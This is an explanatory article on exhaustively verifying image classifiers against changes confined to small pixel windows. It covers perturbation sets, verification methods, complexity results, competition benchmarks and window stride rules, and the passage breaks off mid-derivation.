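# Checking image classifiers exhaustively within small pixel windows: how it is done and what it proves

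## Why every possible change to an image cannot be checked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers are neural networks. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, well-chosen change to a picture can switch the label even though a person sees hardly any difference. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that no change of a specified kind can switch the label of a given picture.

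A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits holds grey-scale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three values per pixel, so a 32 by 32 picture from the CIFAR collections has 3,072. Files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, which makes the smallest possible step 1/255.

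A classifier is a function f that turns such a list x into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a picture of a 7 gets a score of 4.1 for "7", 2.6 for "1" and less for every other digit. Its margin is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. In general, if c is the label of the original picture, the margin of an altered picture x′ is

margin(x′) = f_c(x′) − max f_j(x′), the maximum running over all classes j other than c.

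The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

A robustness claim also needs a perturbation set, the collection of altered pictures that it covers. The classifier has local robustness at a picture x if it gives every picture in the set the same label as x, which means that the lowest margin in the set is not negative. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses nearly the same definition, with the true label in place of the classifier's own. This robustness is called local because each proof covers only one picture and one perturbation set. To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers repeat the check over a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof exists.

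### Measuring a change

Most perturbation sets consist of all pictures within some distance of the original. For example, if a three-pixel picture is altered from (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.86), its pixels change by 0.03, 0 and 0.04.

- The L-infinity distance is the largest single movement, here 0.04. An L-infinity perturbation lets every pixel change by at most a fixed amount epsilon, so the altered picture belongs to the set for epsilon = 0.04 and falls outside the set for epsilon = 0.03.
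- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that moved, here 2. An L0 perturbation lets at most t pixels change, anywhere in the picture and by any amount.

These measures can give very different distances for the same change. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.04 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.04 and an L0 distance of 784. Turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both. The two changes have similar L2 distances (1.12 and 1).

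### How many pictures there are

If each pixel of a 28 by 28 picture is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. A machine that tested a trillion of them every second for a billion years would check only about 3 × 10^28. Limiting the size of the change still leaves too many pictures to check. If each pixel of a 256-level picture can only keep its value or move one level up or down, there are 3^784 possibilities, or roughly 10^374. Most verifiers let pixel values vary continuously, which makes the number of possible pictures infinite.

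Checking all 10^236 images would be pointless anyway, because they include well-drawn examples of every other digit, and no useful classifier would give them all the same label. A sensible perturbation set has to limit how much the pixels can change, how many can change, or where they are.

The number of possible pictures does not by itself rule out a complete check. If every score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the worst picture could be found by setting each pixel to whichever end of its permitted range most lowers the margin between the correct class's score and a rival's. This would take 784 choices for each rival class and cover all 10^374 pictures. The method fails for neural networks because they contain non-linear units. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A pixel change that lowers the margin when one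 set of units is active may raise it when another set is active.

### Attacking and verifying

An attack searches for a counterexample, a picture in the perturbation set that the classifier labels differently from the original. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, moving the result back into the permitted set if it has left it. Finding a counterexample refutes local robustness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, and an attack can miss counterexamples for many pictures. For one MNIST network with epsilon = 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found that the network misclassifies 48.98% of test pictures, either as they are or after a permitted change, whereas the estimate from PGD was 39.22%.

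A verifier tries to prove that no counterexample exists. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier also gives valid proofs, but it may fail to prove a property that holds, because it uses a simplified and somewhat larger set of possible outputs. Every check therefore ends as proved, refuted or undecided. In practice, complete verifiers also leave cases undecided because their running time is limited, but unlike incomplete verifiers, they can resolve more of these cases if they run longer.

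One way to build a complete verifier is mixed-integer programming, a technique for solving systems of linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A ReLU network is linear everywhere except at its ReLUs, so only those need special treatment. Let z be the input of a unit, y its output, and suppose z always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

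y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 turns y ≤ u·a into y ≤ 0, which leaves only y = 0. Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, which leaves only y = z. The verifier then adds the limits on the pixels and the condition that some other class outscores c. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, local robustness holds. The solving time depends heavily on the number of unstable units, each of which can double the number of cases. In the same 2017 experiments, two networks had the same layout with 4,804 ReLUs. One averaged 121 unstable units and took 3.5 seconds per picture, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

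Bound propagation instead works forward from the pixels. Its simplest form passes an interval through each layer. Suppose pixels p and q both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes p + q, and another computes p. Let the margin be the first output minus the second minus 0.3. The outputs lie in [0.8, 1.2] and [0.4, 0.6], so the interval method gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1 and cannot prove that the margin is positive. But the margin equals q − 0.3, which is always at least 0.1. The interval method misses this because it ignores that both units depend on the same p. Linear bound propagation keeps each unit as an expression in the pixels, so p cancels and the proof succeeds. At an unstable ReLU no single linear expression is exact, so the method encloses the unit between straight lines. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017)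 gives the tightest such enclosure for an input z in [l, u] and output y: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, it allows outputs up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer, which is why bound propagation alone is incomplete.

Branch and bound removes the slack in the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. A unit is linear once its state is known, so the verifier picks an unstable unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and recomputes the bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the strongest current tools combine this search with linear bounds on graphics processors.

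### What NP-completeness means here

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given set of images is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly confirms whether it is one, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The opposite question is whether the label holds for every image in the set, which is the guarantee that complete verifiers give. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that this question is coNP-complete, although verification is usually called NP-complete as shorthand.

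These results concern the worst case over all networks. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, they rule out a verifier that is both complete and always fast, but they don't determine how long a particular network and image will take. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes only polynomial time when the number of non-linear units is capped. Having fewer inputs also helps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on each of which it is linear, and a brute-force verifier can check them one by one. With n units per hidden layer, ℓ layers and d inputs, this takes time on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logic problems take to solve. Because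 d is in the exponent, the upper bound on running time is much lower when only a few pixels can vary.

The hard cases can survive random noise. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result by Soltanalian that the problem stays hard even when noise is added to every weight, again under a standard assumption. But trained networks are not noisy worst cases either, so how hard they are to check has to be measured.

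### What verifiers can handle now

The main source of measurements is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. It grew from 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the regular track, many of them on small networks unrelated to images. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551. α,β-CROWN's results on the harder image benchmarks are below.

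| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The VGG16 result is impressive for the size of the network, but it rests on 18 tasks, which range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The benchmark's description also gives no epsilon, the most that each value may change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller and each pixel value may change by only 1/255, yet more than a third of their tasks remained unsolved after 100 seconds each. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers had removed the pictures that simple linear bounds can verify, so the percentages understate success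 on ordinary pictures.

Claims of proof also need some care. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the benchmark's proposers warn that hardly any of its images have counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could score well without anyone noticing. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool NeuralSAT across the regular track, and one for α,β-CROWN.

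Six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained specifically to make proofs easier give a better idea of the usual computing time. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and these alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. On CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, the standard-width network for epsilon = 2/255 labelled 83.54% of pictures correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 66.04%. For epsilon = 8/255, still a faint change, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. General verifiers can therefore produce proofs for whole pictures when epsilon is small, though with a considerable loss of accuracy, but they cannot handle unrestricted changes to every pixel.

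A window check instead limits where the image may change. Only the pixels inside a small rectangle, usually k by k, can vary. The verifier repeats the proof for every position of the rectangle, so it runs many queries, each with few free pixels. These proofs do not cover changes that extend beyond a single window, such as faint noise over the whole image or two altered pixels in opposite corners.

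## Choosing the window, its positions and the permitted pixel values

A window check requires choosing the window's size, its positions on the image, and the values its pixels may have. Two results for "a 5 by 5 window" may cover very different sets of images, so it helps to write the perturbation set as a formula.

Let P be the set of positions, W_p the pixels inside the window at position p, and V_p(x) the permitted contents of that window. The perturbation set of a picture x is

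S(x) = ⋃_{p ∈ P} { x′ : x′ equals x outside W_p, and the part of x′ inside W_p belongs to V_p(x) }.

The symbol ⋃ stands for a union, so an altered image belongs to S(x) if at least one window contains all of its changes.

Research on adversarial patches uses the same construction. A patch is a block of pixels that an attacker overwrites to change the label, for example by putting a printed sticker on an object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes the patch by a mask r, a grid the same size as the picture with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The altered image is r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′, where x is the original picture, x′ is any picture and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the attacker's pixels replace the original ones only inside the patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) has the same formula with the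 0s and 1s swapped. In both papers the patch can be anywhere and have any content.

Because S(x) is a union, the classifier is locally robust on S(x) exactly when it is locally robust at every position. Proving robustness at each position separately therefore proves it for the whole set, and a counterexample at any position disproves robustness on S(x). If no counterexample is known but some positions remain undecided, the whole check is undecided. The proof procedure in *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence against patches, works this way. It checks every combination of window and rival class, and classes the picture as robust only if none fails.

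To check the whole union S(x) in a single proof, most verifiers would need it enclosed in a box, meaning one interval of values for each pixel. If the windows together cover the picture, the smallest such box lets every pixel change at once, which the windows were meant to prevent. Ladner and colleagues explain that the specification format used at VNN-COMP allows a task to list several boxes as alternatives. A complete window check can therefore fit in one file, though the verifier still has to cover every box in it.

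### Window size and the number of positions

A k by k window on an image with H rows and W columns can have its top edge in any of H − k + 1 rows and its left edge in any of W − k + 1 columns. Moving the window one pixel at a time gives (H − k + 1)(W − k + 1) positions.

| Window | Free pixels per proof | Positions on a 28 by 28 image | Positions on a 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 1 | 784 | 50,176 |
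| 2 by 2 | 4 | 729 | 49,729 |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 676 | 49,284 |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 576 | 48,400 |

A larger window requires slightly fewer proofs, but each one is much harder because a k by k window has k² free pixels. In colour pictures each pixel has three values, so a 5 by 5 window has 75 free inputs.

The saving compared with pixels that may be anywhere is enormous. A 28 by 28 image has about 1.56 × 10^10 different sets of four pixels, roughly 21 million times the number of 2 by 2 windows, although each window also contains four pixels. (A later section extends window proofs to such scattered sets.)

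The window has to be at least as large as the largest change that the guarantee should cover. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues therefore assume that the defender has a conservative estimate of the patch size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they consider a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. That is about 32 by 32 pixels on a 224 by 224 picture, but only 4 by 4 on an MNIST digit. A 5 by 5 window covers 3.2% of an MNIST digit but only 0.05% of a 224 by 224 picture, so k alone doesn't show how much of the image the window covers.

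The window's shape also matters. A scratch one pixel wide and six pixels long doesn't fit inside a 5 by 5 window, even though it has far fewer pixels.

### How far the window may move between checks

A larger stride reduces the number of proofs needed. With stride s, the window's left edge is at columns 1, 1 + s, 1 + 2s and so on, and its top edge moves down the rows in the same way. Some patches may then not fit entirely inside any window. Xiang and colleagues face the same problem in *PatchCleanser*, which places masks over a picture to hide a patch. They require every possible patch to fit entirely under at least one mask.

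For square windows the condition is simple. Windows of side k at stride s contain every r by r square if and only if

r ≤ k − s + 1.

The reason can be shown with columns alone, because rows work the same way and the check uses every combination of the two. Suppose the square occupies columns a to a + r − 1 and a window occupies columns b to b + k − 1. The window contains the square's columns exactly when b ≤ a and b + k − 1 ≥ a + r − 1, which means b is one of the k − r + 1 whole numbers from a − (k − r) to a. Windows start every s columns, so one of them must start in this range if k − r + 1 is at least s.

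If k − r + 1 is smaller than s, a square that starts at column s fits into no window. The window that starts at column 1 ends at column k, before the square does, and the next window starts at column s + 1, which is one column too late. (This assumes that the image has room for at least one full step.)

The rule also requires a last window flush with the right and bottom borders. Take 28 columns, k = 5 and s = 3. The left edges 1, 4, 7, …, 22 reach only as far as column 26, and another full step would overshoot the image. An extra window must therefore start at column 24. Each side of an image with N pixels then needs (N − k)/s + 1 starting points, with the fraction rounded up. For 5 by 5 windows on a 28 by 28 image this gives:

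| Stride | Proofs | Largest square that always fits inside a window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 5 by 5 |
| 2 | 169 | 4 by 4 |
| 3 | 81 | 3 by 3 |
| 4 | 49 | 2 by 2 |
| 5 | 36 | 1 by 1 |

At stride 3, 81 successful proofs with 25 free pixels each guarantee robustness for all 676 positions of a 3 by 3 window. Whether they take less computing time than 676 proofs with nine free pixels each depends on how quickly the verifier slows down as the window grows. A 5 by 5 check may also fail where all the 3 by 3 checks would pass, because a counterexample that changes all 25 pixels doesn't show that changes within a 3 by 3 window can alter the classification.

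When the stride equals the window size, the windows form a grid without overlaps, and the rule gives r ≤ 1. Such a grid guarantees robustness only against changes to single pixels, apart from patches that happen to lie inside one cell. Group-Lasso verification, which a later section describes, uses a non-overlapping grid. The diagram shows four cells of a 2 by 2 grid, labelled A to D, with lower-case letters for a 2 by 2 patch that straddles them:

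```
A A B B
A a b B
C c d D
C C D D
```

Suppose the margin is 1.0 and falls by 0.3 for each of the four lower-case pixels that turns white, while the other pixels have no effect. Each cell contains only one of these pixels, so the margin stays at 0.7 or above and all four proofs succeed. But turning the whole patch white lowers the margin to −0.2 and changes the label. On a 28 by 28 image, only 196 of the 729 possible 2 by 2 patches coincide with a grid cell. Another 364 straddle two cells and 169 straddle four.

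### Which values the pixels may take

Researchers use several rules for what a window may contain. The last column of the table gives the number of possible contents for one 3 by 3 window in a grey-scale picture with 256 levels.

| Rule | Meaning | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | Each pixel takes any value from 0 to 1 | 256^9, about 4.7 × 10^21 |
| Within epsilon | Each pixel moves by at most epsilon and stays between 0 and 1 | At most 17^9, about 1.2 × 10^11, for epsilon = 8/255 |
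| Black-or-white | Each pixel is either 0 or 1 | 512 |
| Uniform occlusion | All pixels take one common value | 256 |

Small windows with uniform or black-or-white contents can be checked without a verifier. For all 676 positions of a 3 by 3 window on an MNIST digit, a computer can run the classifier on 173,056 uniform occlusions or 346,112 black-or-white patterns and check every label. This covers every such case for images with 256 pixel levels, but not uniform shades between those levels. Checking black-or-white patterns soon takes much more computation as the window grows, since a 5 by 5 window already has 33.5 million patterns per position.

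The full range contains all the other sets, so a full-range proof at a given position also covers the other three. Similarly, *PatchCensor* (2021) points out that, for patches of a fixed size, a guarantee against the worst possible content also covers natural disturbances. A spot of dirt would be covered, for example, as long as it fits inside the window and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

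The smaller sets mostly don't contain one another. Uniform occlusion and black-or-white patterns share only the all-black and all-white windows. The epsilon set always includes the original picture and grows with epsilon until it equals the full range. It usually leaves out most uniform occlusions, because covering a pen stroke with grey changes some pixels a lot. But in a blank area, where all pixels are 0, it includes every uniform shade up to epsilon.

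It may seem that black and white are the worst values a pixel can have, so that checking them would be enough. This is true if the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, but it can fail with only two ReLUs. Let p be a pixel and let the margin be

0.3 − ReLU(p) + 2·ReLU(p − 0.5).

The margin is 0.3 when the pixel value p is 0 or 1, but −0.2 when p is 0.5. The classifier therefore passes a check that tries only black and white, even though it mislabels the picture when the pixel is mid-grey.

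The set also depends on whether values must stay within the valid range. If a black pixel with value 0 may shift by up to 0.5 in either direction, half of the permitted values are below 0, and no real picture contains them. A proof that covers these values also covers the real pictures. But a counterexample may contain them, and then it doesn't refute robustness on real pictures.

A benchmark's permitted pixel values do not always match its purpose. Ladner and colleagues include a traffic-sign benchmark proposed by Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who mention occlusion as one of the difficulties of recognising signs. But their tasks allow every pixel to change only by a small amount, so a proof wouldn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

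### Checking one chosen region instead of every position

Many published results concern a single region. In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) studied a small classifier for 20-by-20-pixel images of digits, with one hidden layer of 25 units and an accuracy of about 97.5%. Their verifier uses interval bounds and, where these are too loose, halves the range of pixel values and checks each part separately. It stops when it has verified every part, or when a part becomes narrower than a preset tolerance, in which case the result is "uncertain".

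In one experiment, each of the nine pixels in the top-left 3 by 3 corner could shift by up to 0.5 in either direction. For one picture of a 2, the proof took 512 bisections. Halving the range of each of nine pixels once also gives 2^9 = 512 parts. With 16 pixels this would give 65,536 parts, and with 25 pixels 33.5 million, so this kind of splitting soon takes much more computation. The verifier proved the 3 by 3 corner safe for all 5,000 pictures in the experiment. In the 4 by 4 corner, however, a change within the same limits made the network label the 2 as a 1.

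A 3 by 3 window has 324 positions on a picture of this size, and the proofs cover one of them. The failure in the 4 by 4 corner, however, means that the picture fails the complete 4 by 4 check whatever the outcome at the other 288 positions, provided that check permits the same pixel values. Xiang and colleagues don't mention any limit that keeps the shifted pixels within the valid range.

Classifiers also pass the check more easily in a corner. The digits are in the middle of the picture and the corners are nearly always black, so changing a corner doesn't hide a stroke or add anything that resembles part of another digit. Corner pixels also enter fewer calculations in a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture. Without padding at the border, a 5 by 5 filter overlaps a 3 by 3 block at 49 positions if the block is well inside the picture, but at only nine if it is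 in the corner.

But the 4 by 4 result shows that a classifier can fail even at an easy position. One possible reason is that training adjusts each weight in the first layer in proportion to the pixel it multiplies. If a pixel is 0 in every training picture, its weights stay near their random starting values unless the training method also shrinks all weights. A network in which every unit is connected to every pixel may respond strongly to a bright corner because no training picture had one.

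Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, also chose the top-left 3 by 3 corner of MNIST digits, but they computed a probabilistic certificate. They mainly study compilers that translate neural networks into faster code, and they tested LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with two such compilers. Their tool adds a random amount between −epsilon and epsilon to each of the nine pixels and runs the classifier on the result. After enough draws, it certifies that at most 1% of such changes switch the label, with at most a 1% chance of certifying an epsilon wrongly. It then searches for the largest epsilon that passes.

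Of 200 searches, 199 ended with a usable certificate. The median certified epsilon was 14.3 with one compiler and 16.8 with the other, on a scale where black and white are 3.25 apart. The certified epsilon exceeded that distance for 87% and 85% of the pictures, respectively. An attack on the same patch needed changes of similar size. This is consistent with LeNet-5 hardly depending on this corner, at least for realistic pixel values.

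The certificate does not exclude counterexamples, though. A classifier might switch its label whenever all nine pixels become brighter. A random draw brightens all nine with probability 1/512, or about 0.2%, so this classifier would normally be well within the 1% limit even though anyone could construct a counterexample. In the experiment, the certified epsilon was at least as large as the attack's change for 43% of pictures with one compiler and 36% with the other, so the certified range for those pictures includes a change that had already switched the label. Li and colleagues warn that a certificate doesn't imply worst-case robustness.

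A complete check can also search a chosen region first to save time. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, built a complete verifier for networks whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 by translating each network into a logical formula. Their checks allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 levels. The solver first varied only the half of the pixels with the highest saliency, a measure of how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel. If it found no counterexample, it searched again with all pixels.

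Searching half of the pixels first makes sense because any counterexample found there is also a counterexample to the full check. This approach is most useful when counterexamples are common. On 200 digits with photographic backgrounds, the basic version of the method settled 191 at a limit of 1 level and proved 138 of them robust. At 5 levels, it settled 104 and proved three robust, so the other 101 had counterexamples. Narodytska and colleagues don't report how many of these the first search found.

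If the first search finds nothing, however, the remaining pixels still need checking. Saliency depends on the slope at the original picture, and a pixel with no slope there can have a large effect further away. Take two black pixels, p and q, and let the margin be

1 − 0.2·p − ReLU(3q − 1).

At p = q = 0 the ReLU is off, so q has zero saliency and p ranks higher. Turning p white leaves a margin of 0.8, but turning q white lowers it to −1 and changes the label. A proof that covered only p, the more salient pixel, would miss this change.

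A verifier can use saliency to choose the order in which it tries window positions. This may help it find a counterexample early, but to prove that an MNIST digit is robust, it must still verify all 676 positions of a 3 by 3 window. It can leave out a pixel only if it has a proof that the pixel cannot affect the classification, for instance because no path through the network connects the pixel to a class score.

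The VGG16 benchmark at VNN-COMP includes very small changes to large images. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who proposed it, selected the pixels at random. He left changes to the whole picture out of the original version, which appears in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), because they caused a problem with the program that reads the specification files.

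A task with one free pixel checks a 1 by 1 window at one of 50,176 positions. In tasks with several free pixels, the pixels are scattered at random and rarely fit inside a small window. Proofs for these tasks therefore show that a verifier can handle a very large network when few pixels are free, but they don't establish window robustness for any of the pictures. The competition would hardly have time to check every position, because its rules limit a benchmark's total running time to six hours. Checking each pixel of just one 224 by 224 picture would leave about 0.43 seconds per position.

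## Checking one window position at a time

For a picture x, a window size and a rule for the permitted pixel values, the basic procedure of a window check is:

1. Run the classifier on x and note its label and margin. If the label is wrong, the picture cannot count towards certified accuracy and the check can stop.
2. Take the next position. Fix every pixel outside the window at its original value and give each pixel inside the window its permitted interval.
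3. Try a cheap attack, such as PGD restricted to the window or a few hundred random black-and-white patterns. If one of them changes the label, record the position as refuted.
4. Otherwise, compute a lower bound on the margin with bound propagation. If the bound is above zero for every rival class, record the position as proved.
5. Otherwise, start a complete verifier with a time limit. Record its answer, or "undecided" if the time runs out.
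6. Return to step 2 until no position is left. The picture passes if every position ended as proved and fails if any ended as refuted. In all other cases it is undecided.

A 5 by 5 window has 576 positions on an MNIST digit. Bound propagation might prove 540 of them and the complete verifier another 33, while the last three time out. Under the last rule, the picture is then undecided, even though 99.5% of its positions have a proof.

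A single counterexample proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, so it makes sense to run the attack at all positions before starting any proof. The remaining positions can then go to the verifier with the most suspicious first, for example those where the attack found the lowest margin. Song, Wen and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to verification in general in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They split a problem into independent parts, start with the parts most likely to fail and stop at the first counterexample.

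### Why one position is cheap

At a single position, most of the network's input is constant. For example, a unit in the first layer of a fully connected network might have input z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, with z = 2 on the original picture and no weight larger than 0.05 in absolute value. Changing 25 pixels by at most 1 each moves z by at most 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. Since z stays positive for any window contents, the unit stays on and the verifier can treat it as linear. If all 784 pixels could change freely, the same calculation would give a bound of 39.2, and the verifier would have to consider the unit both on and off.

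The window compares less favorably with faint noise. If every pixel may change by 8/255, z can move by up to 784 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 1.23, almost exactly as far as with the full-range window. In a fully connected network for small pictures, a 5 by 5 window may therefore leave about as many units unstable as an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255. But only 25 inputs vary in the window, compared with 784 under the noise, which helps verifiers that split the input ranges. Tjeng and colleagues suggest halving the range of an input where this fixes the state of many ReLUs at once, and the window leaves far fewer ranges to try.

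Convolutional networks gain more, because a change in the window at first affects only nearby units. In a 3 by 3 convolution with stride 1, each output depends on one pixel and its eight neighbours, so only outputs in the window or one step outside it can change. For a 5 by 5 window, that is a 7 by 7 block in each channel (the grid of outputs that one filter produces). On a 28 by 28 grid, the block contains 49 of 784 outputs, or 6%. The other 735 keep their values from the original picture, so the verifier can compute them once and reuse them as constants at every window position that doesn't affect them.

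The affected area grows by one unit on each side with every further layer of this kind. It reaches 81 outputs per channel after two layers, 121 after three and 289 (37% of the grid) after six. If the window is in the middle of the picture, the area fills the grid after twelve layers. Fully connected layers spread the change to all their outputs at once. The saving is therefore greatest in the early layers, which have the most units in many image networks.

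These constants are available because the picture is known. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers the harder problem of whether a classifier is robust for all pictures at once, where the original picture is unknown. Its verifier, VHAGaR, compares two copies of the network, one for the original picture and one for the altered picture. It constrains each pixel outside the patch to have the same value in both pictures.

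Training can also make the queries easier. Tjeng and colleagues observed that sparser weights help verification, and they propose a training penalty that increases the number of ReLUs with a fixed state. A cheap query still has to run many times, though. At one second each, the 576 positions of a 5 by 5 window take almost ten minutes per digit. (The next section shows how several positions can share one proof.)

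### Trying every possible content

Running the classifier on every altered picture instead of using a verifier soon becomes too slow. The table gives the number of runs for one MNIST digit and the time they would take at an assumed million runs per second.

| Window | Permitted values | Runs of the classifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 256 levels | 784 × 256 = 200,704 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 by 3 | Black or white | 676 × 512 = 346,112 | 0.3 seconds |
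| 5 by 5 | Black or white | 576 × 2^25 ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 | 5.4 hours |
| 2 by 2 | 256 levels | 729 × 256^4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^12 | 36 days |
| 3 by 3 | 256 levels | 676 × 256^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion years |

Where it is feasible, enumeration has one advantage over most verifiers, which is that it runs the classifier exactly as deployed, rounding errors included.

Enumeration is a proof only if it covers every input the classifier can receive. If the changes occur in a stored 8-bit file and the program only divides each value by 255, trying all 256 levels covers every possible value. If the program first shrinks the picture, it may average a pixel of level 100 with one of level 101 and pass 100.5 to the network. Enumeration must then change the stored pixels and rerun the shrinking step each time, because trying the 256 levels directly at the network's input would miss values such as 100.5.

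Conversely, a verifier that treats pixel values as continuous may find a counterexample that needs a pixel at level 100.4, but stored pictures use only whole levels. Rounding the pixels and running the classifier again shows whether the rounded picture also changes the label. If it doesn't, the position is still undecided for stored pictures, because another combination of whole levels might change the label.

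### When a grid of test points is enough

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out conditions under which testing finitely many points proves something about a whole region. Their search starts at the original picture and applies small steps, called manipulations, in every permitted order until it leaves the region. Two conditions make the search exhaustive:

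- The boxes that the steps span must together cover the region.
- Each step must be minimal. This means that it has no intermediate point where the label differs from the labels at both ends.

The guarantee depends mainly on the second condition. Under this condition, any label change within a minimal step also shows up at one of the step's ends, so testing the ends is enough. Huang and colleagues justify the condition for images by noting that pixels have 8-bit values, so there is nothing between one level and the next. They concede that searching exhaustively in such steps is impractical, as is computing minimal manipulations.

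One of their experiments shows how a coarse grid fails. They trained a small network to tell points above a curve from points below it, with over 99% accuracy. They then took the square extending 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), and tested that point and the eight others reached by steps of 1.0. All nine had the same label, although the square contained points with the other label. A second search, which varied two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, found a change of label.

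For pictures, their tool DLV searched hidden layers too, but only a selected part of them. On MNIST it varied at most 150 of the 21,632 units in the first hidden layer, choosing those whose values were furthest from the average. With up to 40 units varied, it could report pictures as safe through all layers, but with up to 100, most pictures had a counterexample. The tool also approximated the relation between the steps in successive layers, because calculating it exactly made the steps unmanageably small. Its "safe" verdicts for pictures therefore guarantee less than the theorem does, and they don't cover all possible contents of any pixel window.

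A coarser grid can still give a proof if there is a limit on how fast the margin changes. Suppose a rigorous calculation shows that the margin changes by at most s per unit of change in any one pixel. If we test a 2 by 2 window at 16 evenly spaced levels per pixel, the levels are 1/15 apart. Any permitted content is then within 1/30 of a test point in each of the four pixels, so its margin is at most 4s/30 lower than at that point. For s = 2, a margin above 0.27 at every test point proves that no content at that window position changes the classification, even if pixel values are continuous. Checking all 729 positions takes 48 million runs instead of 3.1 × 10^12. However, rigorous limits on s tend to be loose for deep networks, and the required margin rises in proportion to s.

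### Binarized networks: one colour is easy, free pixels can be hard

In some networks, the label changes only at values one can calculate in advance. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study networks whose hidden units output +1 if their input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. They prove that checking uniform occlusion with a colour c takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network and picture.

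Fix the position and look at unit k in the first layer. The pixels outside the window contribute a constant. Those inside all equal c, so their contribution is c times the sum of their weights. The unit's input is therefore a straight line,

z_k = m_k·c + q_k,

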